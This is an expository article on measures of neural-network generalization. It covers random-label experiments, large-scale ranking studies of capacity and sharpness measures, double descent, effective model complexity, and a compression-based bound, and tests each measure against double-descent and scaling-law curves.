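# How double descent and neural scaling laws test measures of generalization

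## Generalization measures and what it takes to test one

Generalization is a machine learning model's ability to predict well on new examples from the same source as its training data. Researchers have proposed dozens of quantities to explain or forecast it, including the model's number of parameters, the size of its weights, and the flatness of the training loss around the point where training stopped. Two regularities in experiments limit which of these can be right. As a model grows, its error on new data often falls, climbs to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Error on new data also tends to fall as a fixed power of the amount of training data, the size of the model or the training computation, and these fitted power laws are called scaling laws.

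A classifier $h$ assigns a label $h(x)$ to an input $x$. Its training error is the share of its $n$ labelled training examples that it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong, which experimenters estimate on data kept out of training. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. Large networks often fit their training sets perfectly, in which case the gap equals the test error.

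Anyone with spare data can estimate test error directly, so a further measure needs a reason. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) argue that a held-out estimate, though accurate, depends on every detail of one particular set of weights and so has almost no content as a theory. It doesn't explain why one of two networks with perfect training scores does better on new images, or show how much another 10,000 examples would help. A generalization measure is a quantity meant to answer such questions. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) allow a measure to depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on a validation set.

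Some measures come with a theorem. A generalization bound, in the form that Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, give it, guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set that

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{C}{n^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Here $C$ is the capacity, which measures how rich a set of functions the model class or the training procedure can produce. A bound above 1 is vacuous because no error rate exceeds 1. Other measures are based only on experiment and intuition.

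### The families of measure

The oldest measures count. If training can return only one of a finite set $H$ of models, the gap of every model in the set is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each takes about 53 million bits to specify. With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives a bound of roughly 19, which is valid but uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For continuous weights, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces $\ln|H|$. It is the largest number of points that the model class can label in every possible way, and in neural networks it grows with the number of parameters.

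Weight norms measure the size of the weights rather than their number. Examples are the distance between the trained weights and their starting values, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch an input), and the path norm, which adds up the products of weights along every route from input to output. Researchers often combine a norm with the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct label exceeds the best score of any wrong one. Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show why this can work better than counting weights. This method picks the linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin. Explaining its low error with VC dimension requires many more examples than input dimensions, whereas explaining it with the margin does not involve the dimension. The same example shows a weakness of norms, because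 multiplying all the weights by ten after training makes the norm ten times larger without changing any prediction.

Flatness describes how little the training loss changes when one perturbs the trained weights, and sharpness is its opposite. An old argument based on description length holds that a flat minimum tolerates imprecise weights, so it takes fewer bits to write down and ought to generalize better. Zhang (2025) explains the standard objection in the Oxford thesis *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning*. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and set negative ones to zero, one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive factor and divide the next layer's by the same factor. The network still computes the same function, but its flatness can take almost any value.

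PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds drop the assumption that all models are equally plausible. They use a distribution $P$ over models that is fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a model $h$ that fits all $n$ training examples perfectly then has test error of at most $(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta})/n$. The general version allows a distribution $Q$ over models after training. Its capacity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$, which is roughly the extra information needed to specify a model from $Q$ to someone who knows only $P$. Compression bounds use the length of a code for the model as $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$. If a trained network can be compressed to $q$ weights with $r$ possible values each, the capacity is about $q \ln r$.

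The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model drawn at random from the prior fits the entire training set. Valle-Pérez and Louis used it to derive a bound on test error, whose leading term is the logarithm of one over that probability, divided by the number of training examples. If a random network fits 1,000 training labels with probability $e^{-100}$, the bound is roughly 10 per cent before small corrections. Unlike a norm or a flatness score, the bound can be computed without a trained network, so it doesn't reflect the choice of optimizer.

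### Networks that fit random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that did most to discredit the capacity of a whole model class as a measure of generalization. Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one, and trained ordinary image-recognition networks on the result without retuning anything. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100 per cent accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78 per cent on test images, which is chance. Trained on the true labels with the same regularizers switched off, it reached 100 per cent on the training images and 85.75 per cent on the test images. On ImageNet, with a million images in 1,000 categories, a network fitted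 95.20 per cent of the random labels. Training on random labels took longer than on real ones by only a small constant factor.

The two CIFAR-10 runs, one with real labels and one with random labels, have the same architecture, optimizer, parameter count and number of examples, so any capacity measure that depends only on these has the same value in both. The gap is about 14 percentage points with real labels and 90 with random ones. A bound that covers both runs must allow for a gap of 90 points, which makes it useless for the run with real labels. Rademacher complexity, a data-dependent relative of VC dimension, has the same problem. It is the average degree to which a class can match random plus-or-minus-one labels on the given inputs, so for a class that can fit any labels it is about 1, its maximum. Uniform stability, a bound on how much a training algorithm's output changes when one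 example is swapped, can't distinguish the runs either, because its definition ignores the labels. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights that can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, which suggests that the ability to fit random labels is not peculiar to the networks they trained. For 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, the construction needs 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their Inception network.

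Neither explicit regularization nor a limit on which models training can reach rescues the classical account. Turning off both weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random cropping of the images lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates why the second explanation fails. If training reached only a small, simple part of the model class, training error on random labels would be high, and it is not.

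Classical theory is still mathematically valid. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that it explains why the number of examples must grow with capacity, but that worst-case counting is too coarse for large networks on natural data. A better measure has to depend on the data, or on which of the many perfectly fitting solutions training returns. Norms, flatness, PAC-Bayes quantities and the marginal likelihood can all meet that condition, so it doesn't show which of them predict generalization well.

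### Ranking trained networks

Almost all the bounds available in 2019 were vacuous, so comparing their values with measured error would have revealed little. Jiang and colleagues used a weaker test, checking whether a measure could rank many trained networks correctly by generalization gap. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer) with three values each, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks on CIFAR-10. Repeat runs and a second dataset, the house-number photographs of SVHN, brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at a fixed training loss because differences in training loss would otherwise have predicted the gap. They then evaluated more than 40 measures.

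"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" first scores a measure with Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the network with the larger measure also has the larger generalization gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and τ is the average over all pairs. A measure can get a fairly high τ by tracking only one setting. For example, one that tracked depth perfectly and ordered networks of equal depth at random would reach τ = 0.362. The paper therefore prefers a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting, averages within each of the seven settings, and then averages across them. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on Ψ.

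| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Bound from spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The most striking scores are negative. More parameters went with a smaller gap, and the spectral-norm bound's ranking of networks was closer to backwards than to random. Ψ understates how poorly parameter count does, because five of its seven components are zero for hyperparameters that don't change the count, such as the learning rate. On depth alone, parameter count scores −0.909. Sharpness did best, with a higher Ψ than a noisy copy of the gap itself. These results cover only small convolutional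 networks on two image datasets, and Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards finding causes.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because they thought a theory should be judged by its worst failures, which an average hides. They tested 24 of the measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different learning rates, widths, depths and training-set sizes. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect, such as depth 3 against depth 4, with ten random seeds for each. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in error was within sampling noise, counted how often the measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order, and reported the worst case. Across 1.6 million comparisons, each of the 24 measures was wrong every time on at least one pair of configurations.

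That is a severe criterion, since one bad pair among thousands counts against a measure as much as failure in every pair. It is more useful to look at training set size, depth and width separately. Most measures got the effect of extra training data right, though some bounds built on products of matrix norms rose with more data in shallow, narrow networks. When depth changed, most measures failed in most pairs. Changes in width gave the measures hardly anything to predict. Only 328 of 4,000 pairs showed a difference larger than noise, because the networks were already so big that widening them barely affected generalization.

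The two studies agree that the path norm and flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures do comparatively well on average and that spectral norms do badly. They disagree about how well measures predict the effect of depth on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues found good measures, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none much better than a coin flip. The disagreement may be due to differences between the networks, most of which used dropout in the earlier study but not in the later one. A weakness of the method is that a measure's score depends on which networks the experimenter chose to train.

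The same difficulty appears in newer work. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested measures on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 images and found that a measure's success on clean images does not reliably carry over to corrupted ones. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports that its measure's correlation with the generalization gap is 0.491 for DenseNet-121 and 0.076 for VGG-16. The paper describes this as a consistent positive relation, but a correlation of 0.076 accounts for less than one per cent of the variance. Counting violations of the expected order is still common despite these problems, for example in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026), which scores measures in pairs.

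A measure can rank models perfectly by test error and still be wrong about how much the error changes, because a ranking records only the direction of a change. Suppose test error falls as $n^{-0.3}$ while a measure falls as $n^{-1}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, the error shrinks about fourfold and the measure a hundredfold, but the measure still ranks the models perfectly.

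### The two curves as outside checks

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model class grows. It falls while the model picks up real structure, then rises once the model starts fitting chance patterns in the sample. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) tested larger models in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They fitted random-feature models, in effect two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial values, to 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error traced the U and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model's classifications were no better than guesses. This peak marks the interpolation threshold, the point at which a training procedure can just fit every training example. With more features, the error dropped below the bottom of the U. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*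 (2024) describes a similar peak that can appear as training goes on. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) covers one that can appear as the number of examples varies, so that adding data can increase test error.

The other curve is the learning curve, which plots test error against $n$. For deep networks it follows a power law, $\text{error} \approx c\,n^{-\alpha}$, over a long range, which appears on logarithmic axes as a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. If the error is 20 per cent at 1,000 examples, it falls to 2 per cent at 100,000 when $\alpha = 0.5$, but only to 6.3 per cent when $\alpha = 0.25$. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, the exponent depends mainly on the data and little on the architecture, and is smaller for harder datasets. Researchers have fitted similar laws to the loss of language models as a function of model size and computation.

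Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, name double descent and scaling laws as external checks on diagnostics, and they observe that earlier large comparisons often looked only at signs. The checks are external because one can draw both curves without computing any measure. These checks also test more than direction, since a measure has to turn where the error turns along a double-descent curve and fall at the same rate as the error along a learning curve. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) identifies the same two observations as the quantitative facts that would make a theory of deep learning worth having.

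Both curves appear only under certain conditions. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent appears when one measures complexity by parameter count, that early stopping can remove it, and that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. The power law is therefore the more relevant test for a measure meant for language models. Double descent is also not specific to deep learning, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back some three decades before the recent wave of interest.

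### Ranking, scaling and bounding

People make different claims about a generalization measure and often conflate them. A measure ranks if larger values go with larger errors. It scales if it follows the shape of the error, with the same exponent or a peak in the same place. It bounds the error if the error lies below it with high probability. A measure can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the constant 1 bounds every error rate but cannot rank them. Dividing the test error by ten would give a measure that ranks and scales perfectly but is not an upper bound on the error.

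Double descent can refute the claim that a measure ranks networks by how well they generalize. Test error rises with model size just before the interpolation threshold and falls after it, so a measure that only rises with model size cannot rank networks correctly on both sides of the peak. Learning curves are a weaker test of ranking, because nearly any measure with the number of training examples $n$ in its denominator falls as $n$ grows. They rule out only measures whose capacity term grows faster than the denominator.

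The VC bound fails to match the learning curve, which shows how test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The bound falls as $1/n$ for networks that fit their training data perfectly, and as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in general, regardless of the dataset. Measured exponents differ between datasets and are often well below 1. A measure can therefore correctly predict that error falls with each increase in $n$ but still get the rate wrong.

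Double descent and scaling curves cannot contradict a proven bound. For example, no experiment could contradict a theorem that an error rate is at most 19. But the curves can undermine the explanation people attach to a bound, that its capacity term is the reason the error is low. The VC bound falls as $1/n$, while the error falls as $n^{-0.3}$. A valid bound cannot fall faster than the error forever, because it would eventually drop below the error. But the VC dimension of a modern network is so much larger than its training set that the two lines would cross only at far more examples than anyone has, so at realistic sizes the slope of the bound does not indicate the slope of the error. Nor does a bound that is tight at a single point. A bound of 15 per cent for a network whose test error is 10 per cent at 50,000 examples is an achievement, but it is compatible with any slope.

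## Parameter count and effective model complexity tested on the double-descent curve

Parameter count is the simplest measure to test against double descent because most plots of the curve already have it on the horizontal axis. Experiments on ordinary neural networks rule it out as a predictor of test error. They also rule out subtler measures that describe a whole model class rather than the particular network that training produces.

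### Peaks over model size

Researchers observed double descent before it had a name. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it to 1989, when Vallet and co-authors fitted classifiers to artificial data by minimum-norm linear regression and saw the error fall twice as they added examples. In 1990 Opper and co-authors proved for certain large systems that the error falls as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1. Skurichina and Duin reported in 1998 that adding purely random features could improve a classifier at the peak. In 2000 Duin published curves on real data that look much like the modern ones.

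Belkin and colleagues found that the test error of random-feature models peaked at 10,000 features on 10,000 handwritten digits, and did so again on equally large samples of CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts. They then trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. With squared loss, the network had to match ten output numbers per image, or 40,000 in all. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or only 50 hidden units.

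It took some care to make this peak visible. Small networks often got stuck at poor solutions, so Belkin and colleagues started each one from the trained weights of a smaller one, which made training error fall steadily with size. With random starting weights throughout, the results varied much more, though the peak could still be made out. The peak also covers a narrow range of network sizes, so a coarse sweep can miss it.

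For a small network trained with squared loss, the double-descent peak occurred where the number of parameters was about the number of training examples times the number of classes, but this is not a general rule. Belkin and colleagues extrapolated from it that ImageNet, with about a million images and a thousand classes, might need a billion parameters before a network could fit it. That looks doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues had already fitted 95 per cent of random ImageNet labels with far fewer parameters.

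Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, moved to architectures that practitioners were using. They varied the width of ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier), a five-layer convolutional network (CNN) with 1,558,026 parameters at its standard width, and a six-layer Transformer for translation. They trained the image networks for far longer than usual, with either 4,000 passes through the data using the Adam optimizer or 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and by default without weight decay or dropout. To add label noise, they gave a chosen share of the training images random wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout training.

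| Network and task | Label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | no | no |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| Five-layer CNN with SGD, CIFAR-10 | 0% | no | no |
| Five-layer CNN with SGD, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| Five-layer CNN with SGD, CIFAR-100 | 0% | yes | no |
| Transformer, German–English translation | 0% | yes | no |

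When test error peaked as model size increased, the peak was close to the width at which training error reached zero. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more label noise, data augmentation or extra examples, moved the peak towards wider networks. The peak's height varied much more than its position. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the test error of ResNet-18 levelled off around the threshold, and adding label noise produced a peak. The five-layer CNN, trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels without augmentation, had a peak when trained with Adam but not with SGD.

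Nakkiran and colleagues explain this informally. At the threshold, effectively only one network of the given size fits the training data, and forcing it to fit a few wrong labels makes its predictions on other inputs much worse. A larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and SGD finds one that fits the wrong labels with little effect on its other predictions. They regard label noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the model family can easily represent, which would explain why CIFAR-100 and translation produced peaks without label noise.

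### Peaks over training time and sample size

The same team held the architecture fixed and tracked test error during training. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, a wide ResNet-18's test error fell, rose around the time its training error approached zero, then fell again. With 10 per cent noise, the final error could be below the first minimum. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, so stopping early gave the best result. Very small networks kept improving throughout. The peak in test error during training appeared with Adam, SGD and SGD plus momentum, each under three learning-rate schedules.

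In a January 2026 replication, *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent of the labels wrong. The largest has about 14 million parameters, going by the layer sizes they list. It learned the correctly labelled images in its first 100 epochs (passes through the data). Its test loss rose between epochs 100 and 7,000, while it also learned the wrong labels, and then fell until epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks showed no second descent even after a million epochs, although both ended up fitting the wrong labels about as well as the largest did, and even the smallest has 3.7 million parameters for 50,000 images.

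More data can also make a network worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers on either 4,000 or 18,000 samples of German–English text. The larger sample usually gave a lower test loss, but it also shifted the peak towards larger models, because fitting more data takes a larger model. For some intermediate model sizes, training on 4.5 times as much data therefore gave a higher test loss. The effect was milder for the five-layer CNN on CIFAR-10, where four times as many images brought no improvement across a range of widths.

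### What the peak rules out

A measure that only rises with width, such as parameter count, cannot rank networks correctly by test error on both sides of the peak. Reversing it, so that larger values predict lower error, gives the correct ranking from the peak to the widest network but the wrong one from the first valley to the peak.

Adding training error to a capacity measure, as many classical bounds do, helps match the double-descent curve only before the interpolation threshold. While a network is too small to fit its data, widening it lowers training error and raises the capacity term, so their sum can trace a U. Past the threshold, training error stays at zero and the capacity term keeps rising while test error falls.

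No function of parameter count and sample size alone, even one that can fall as well as rise, can track the peak in test error across noise levels, because label noise moves the peak without changing either quantity. Nakkiran and colleagues make this objection to VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, neither of which depends on the true labels.

These measures are even less able to explain how test loss changes during training, because an architecture's parameter count, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity stay constant throughout a run. The largest network of Kubo and colleagues would get the same score at epoch 100, when it had learned only the clean labels, at epoch 7,000, when its test loss was near its worst, and at epoch 100,000, after the loss had recovered. Weight norms and flatness change during training, so they might track the test loss as it falls, rises and falls again.

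### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed a replacement for parameter count that takes the labels and the training procedure into account. They treat everything that turns a training set into a classifier, including the architecture, the optimizer and the number of steps, as one procedure $T$. Its effective model complexity (EMC) is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

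$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\Big\{\, n \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{S\sim D^{n}}\big[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))\big] \le \varepsilon \,\Big\}.$$

Here $D$ is the source of the data, $S$ is a sample of $n$ labelled examples from it, and $\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))$ is the trained classifier's error on its training sample. There is no principled way to choose the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and Nakkiran and colleagues used 0.1.

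The hypothesis compares effective model complexity (EMC) with $n$, the actual number of training examples. It predicts that any change to the training procedure that raises EMC will lower test error if EMC is well below or well above $n$, but may raise or lower test error if the two are roughly equal. For example, a procedure with an EMC of 20,000 is far above the threshold at $n$ = EMC when trained on 2,000 examples and far below it when trained on 200,000. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 20,000 examples moves the procedure to the threshold, where the extra data may raise test error.

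Comparing EMC with the number of training examples, $n$, covers all three kinds of peak. Widening a network or training it for longer raises its EMC, so either can take it past the threshold. Adding examples raises $n$ while EMC stays fixed. Label noise lowers EMC because noisy labels are harder to fit, so a network must be wider to reach the threshold. For random-feature models on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, EMC equals the number of features, and error peaked along the line where the number of features equaled the number of examples.

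The hypothesis does not predict the height of the peak. ResNet-18 passes through the point where EMC equals $n$ with or without label noise in CIFAR-10, but the error peaks there with noise and is flat without it. The hypothesis also does not specify the width of the critical interval, which makes it hard to refute. The three networks of Kubo and colleagues could all fit their 50,000 images, but only the largest recovered. The other two are consistent with the hypothesis if they lie inside the critical interval, but the definition gives no independent way to check whether they do. EMC also rises with width and training time, so on its own it ranks networks no better than parameter count does. It is useful for locating the peak once divided by the number of training examples.

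Computing effective model complexity (EMC) takes many training runs, whereas estimating test error takes one run and a held-out set. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) first train a network on a small sample. If it classifies every example correctly, they train it again from new random weights on a larger sample, and continue until it fails. After a failure, they repeat the training three more times with different random seeds. To check that a failure isn't due to stopping too soon, they also confirm that the gradient is small, the training loss has settled, and the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has no negative eigenvalues. The whole procedure gives the EMC of only one network size. Measuring a network that can fit more than the available training set also requires extra data, so they generated 20 million synthetic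 images.

Measurements show that parameter count is a poor substitute for effective model complexity, the number of examples a network can be trained to fit. Networks trained with standard optimizers usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters, although CNNs could fit more images than they had parameters when the labels were true. Networks fitted more examples when trained with SGD than with gradient descent on the full training set, and more with ReLU units than with sigmoid units. Networks of a given size could fit many more MNIST digits than ImageNet photographs.

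Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues then used EMC as a generalization measure. They computed it with true labels and with random ones, and found on CIFAR-100 that the difference predicted how well a network generalizes. Part of this relation arises because good generalization itself raises the EMC for true labels. When new images are added to the training set, a network that already classifies 90 per cent of them correctly has to memorize only the remaining 10 per cent.

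### Conditions that remove the peak

Some training methods flatten or remove the peak in test error. If a measure explains double descent, its own peak must flatten or disappear under the same conditions.

The theory is firmest for tuned regularization. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients. For Gaussian inputs that vary equally in all directions, they proved that an additional example never raises the expected test error if the penalty is at its best strength or stronger, whatever the dimension, sample size, noise level and true coefficients. They also proved that, with the best penalty, a larger model is never worse in a related setting where the model sees only a random projection of the input. The guarantee does not hold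 for all data, since they constructed a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies from input to input. In experiments, tuned penalties also removed the non-monotonic behaviour from random-feature classifiers and convolutional networks.

Removing the double-descent peak with weight decay requires tuning. In *Deep Double Descent*, five-layer CNNs trained with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005 still showed peaks in test error over both width and training time. The paper also varied weight decay between 0 and 0.1 on ResNet-18, and test error followed much the same pattern as it does over model size. A weaker penalty acts like a larger model because it lets the training procedure fit more data.

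Early stopping often removes the peak too. When each model was stopped at its best point, the translation experiments showed no peak, and more training text always helped. This agrees with the EMC hypothesis, since a procedure that stops before it fits its training set never reaches the interpolation threshold. However, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels still had a peak in test error at an intermediate width, even when Nakkiran and colleagues picked the best epoch for each network.

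Nakkiran and colleagues found that combining several networks lowers the error most around the interpolation threshold, where the peak is. They trained five ResNet-18s at each width, each on labels with freshly drawn 15 per cent noise, and combined their predictions by vote. Combining networks also helped most there for CNNs trained without label noise. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, eliminated the peak entirely with a method called MultiSWAG. They trained a network several times from different starting points, fitted a Gaussian distribution over the weights around each solution, drew networks from all of these distributions and averaged their predicted probabilities.

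The learning method can also matter by itself. Loog and colleagues point out that the linear support vector machine improved steadily in the same early studies in which the error of minimum-norm regression peaked.

Parameter count and VC dimension do not change with a penalty or early stopping, so they would fail this test even if some function of them peaked in the right place. Weight norms do change with both, so they can in principle pass those parts of the test. Averaging the predictions of five networks is a problem for any measure computed from a single network, because each network's score stays the same while the averaged prediction is much better than any one network's at the threshold.

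### A bound that separates the class from the fitted network

The effect of averaging suggests that the peak comes largely from relying on one fitted network. In November 2026 this idea received a mathematical form. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, work with log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct label, measured in nats. No predictor can have an average log loss below the entropy of the data, $H(P^*)$, where $P^*$ is the true source. For a network that maximizes the probability of its $n$ training examples, with average test loss $L_n(P^*)$, Cheng and Spiegel prove that

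$$L_n(P^*) - H(P^*) \;\le\; \underbrace{R_n(P^*) - R_n(P^*_\Theta)}_{\text{approximation and shift}} + \underbrace{B^*(\Theta)}_{\text{minimax regret}} + \underbrace{\Gamma^{\pi}(\Theta)}_{\text{prior cost}} + \underbrace{\sup_{\theta_0\in\Theta}\Delta^{\pi}(\theta_0)}_{\text{single fit versus average}}.$$

$\Theta$ is the model class, for example all networks of a given width, and $P^*_\Theta$ is the member of the class closest to the truth. $R_n(P)$ is the excess loss of the fitted network when the data come from $P$. The approximation-and-shift term is the change in excess loss from replacing the truth with its nearest model in the class. The minimax regret is the worst-case excess loss of the best possible prediction rule, given only that the truth lies in $\Theta$. The Bayes predictor for a prior $\pi$ averages the predictions of all models in the class, weighted by how well they explain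 the data, and the prior cost is this predictor's additional worst-case loss over the best rule. The last term is the most by which the single fitted network's loss can exceed the Bayes predictor's when the truth is in the class.

Adding and subtracting $R_n(P^*_\Theta)$ separates the approximation-and-shift term from the fitted network's excess loss under a truth inside the class. This excess loss is at most its worst case over the class, which is no larger than the worst-case loss of the Bayes average plus the largest difference between the fitted network and the Bayes average. The worst-case loss of the Bayes average is, by definition, the minimax regret plus the prior cost.

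The minimax regret never falls as the class grows. If $\Theta_1$ is contained in $\Theta_2$, any prediction rule's worst-case regret over $\Theta_2$ is at least as large as over $\Theta_1$, because $\Theta_2$ includes every possible truth in $\Theta_1$. This holds for every rule, so it also holds for the best one. The minimax regret therefore cannot explain why test loss falls after the peak. Cheng and Spiegel illustrate this with a toy model that estimates probabilities in $d$ bins from 64 data points, where they can compute all the terms. With four or more bins, the approximation-and-shift term is zero, the regret rises with $d$, and the difference between the single fit and the average rises and then falls.

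They could not compute the terms for neural networks, so they chose a setting that eliminates one of them. They trained five-layer CNNs of different widths on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Each label then has a true probability of 1/10 for any image. A network of any width can express this by setting its last layer to zero, so the true distribution is in the class and the approximation-and-shift term vanishes. At each width, they trained eight networks with SGD. They approximated the Bayes average with eight runs of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy variant of gradient descent, and kept ten networks from each run.

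At width 14, near the interpolation threshold, the single networks had a mean test loss of 8.659 nats. The posterior average had a loss of 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, which is the best any predictor can achieve on random labels. A loss of 8.659 means that a single network typically gave the actual label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The whole difference of 6.356 nats comes from unwarranted confidence. Classification error does not reflect this difference, because confident and hesitant guesses are both wrong nine times out of ten. With 20 per cent random labels, test loss again peaked for the single networks but showed no pronounced peak for the posterior average.

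Width 14 also shows that parameter count can be far off in locating the peak. A network of this width has about 76,000 parameters, based on the description of its layers. Multiplying the number of examples by the number of classes, which located the peak for Belkin and colleagues, would put it at 500,000 parameters.

The experiment supports the single-fit term as a major source of the peak, but the evidence is not conclusive. If the sampler were perfect, the measured difference would be a lower bound on that term. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the average's loss by at most 0.019 nats, which is some evidence of convergence but does not establish it. The Langevin runs involve a prior and added noise as well as averaging, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging. When Cheng and Spiegel averaged ordinary SGD networks trained on random labels, the peak shrank but was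 still there with 16 networks. Averaging alone may therefore account for only part of the 6.356 nats. With 20 per cent noise, averages of 32 or 64 SGD networks had no peak in classification error. The single-fit term is part of an upper bound on the loss, so its peak need not be what makes the true loss peak.

The monotonicity argument doesn't depend on these experiments, and it applies to VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and the logarithm of the number of models in a finite class as well as to the minimax regret. None of these measures can fall when models are added to a class, because the class can still produce every labelling it could before. A wider network can usually reproduce a narrower one by setting the surplus weights to zero, so the classes are nested and every such measure rises or stays level throughout the second descent. Any measure that falls there has to depend on which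 member of the class training finds, or on how the predictions of many members combine. Class-based theory can take account of the trained network by restricting the class to networks whose weight norm is no larger than that network's, and such a class may shrink as the width grows.

### Constructed curves and practical relevance

A measure doesn't have to produce exactly one peak. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, proved that in linear regression the test error can have any number of peaks, placed wherever one chooses. They keep the number of examples $n$ fixed and reveal the input features one at a time. While there are fewer features than examples, an additional feature never lowers the excess error, whatever the data. From $n+8$ features onwards, any sequence of rises and falls is possible. When the true coefficients are zero, adding a suitable Gaussian feature lowers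 the error, and adding a feature whose values cluster around three separate points raises it.

Changing the order of the features changes the curve even though the full dataset stays the same. Therefore, no function of the number of features and the number of examples can predict test error in general, even for linear regression. Chen and colleagues add that complicated curves are rare outside such constructions and conclude that realistic curves reflect how typical data interact with the learning algorithm. However, extra peaks can also arise in less contrived settings. In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), a regression on 100 examples shows a single peak, and adding copies of the data with features shuffled within small blocks produces more.

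For linear and random-feature models, theorists can derive the double-descent peak from the spectrum of the data and the level of noise. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), no complete account of this kind exists for deep nonlinear networks. The test of a generalization measure in deep learning is therefore whether it matches curves from experiments.

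Some researchers doubt that double-descent curves matter much. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar class double descent as an edge case, which challenges intuitions but is not prominent in applications. They write that explaining an inconsequential phenomenon may be "no more useful than solving a puzzle". The peak is indeed rare when practitioners use weight decay or early stopping. In those settings, parameter count ranks networks fairly well if a higher count is taken to predict better generalization.

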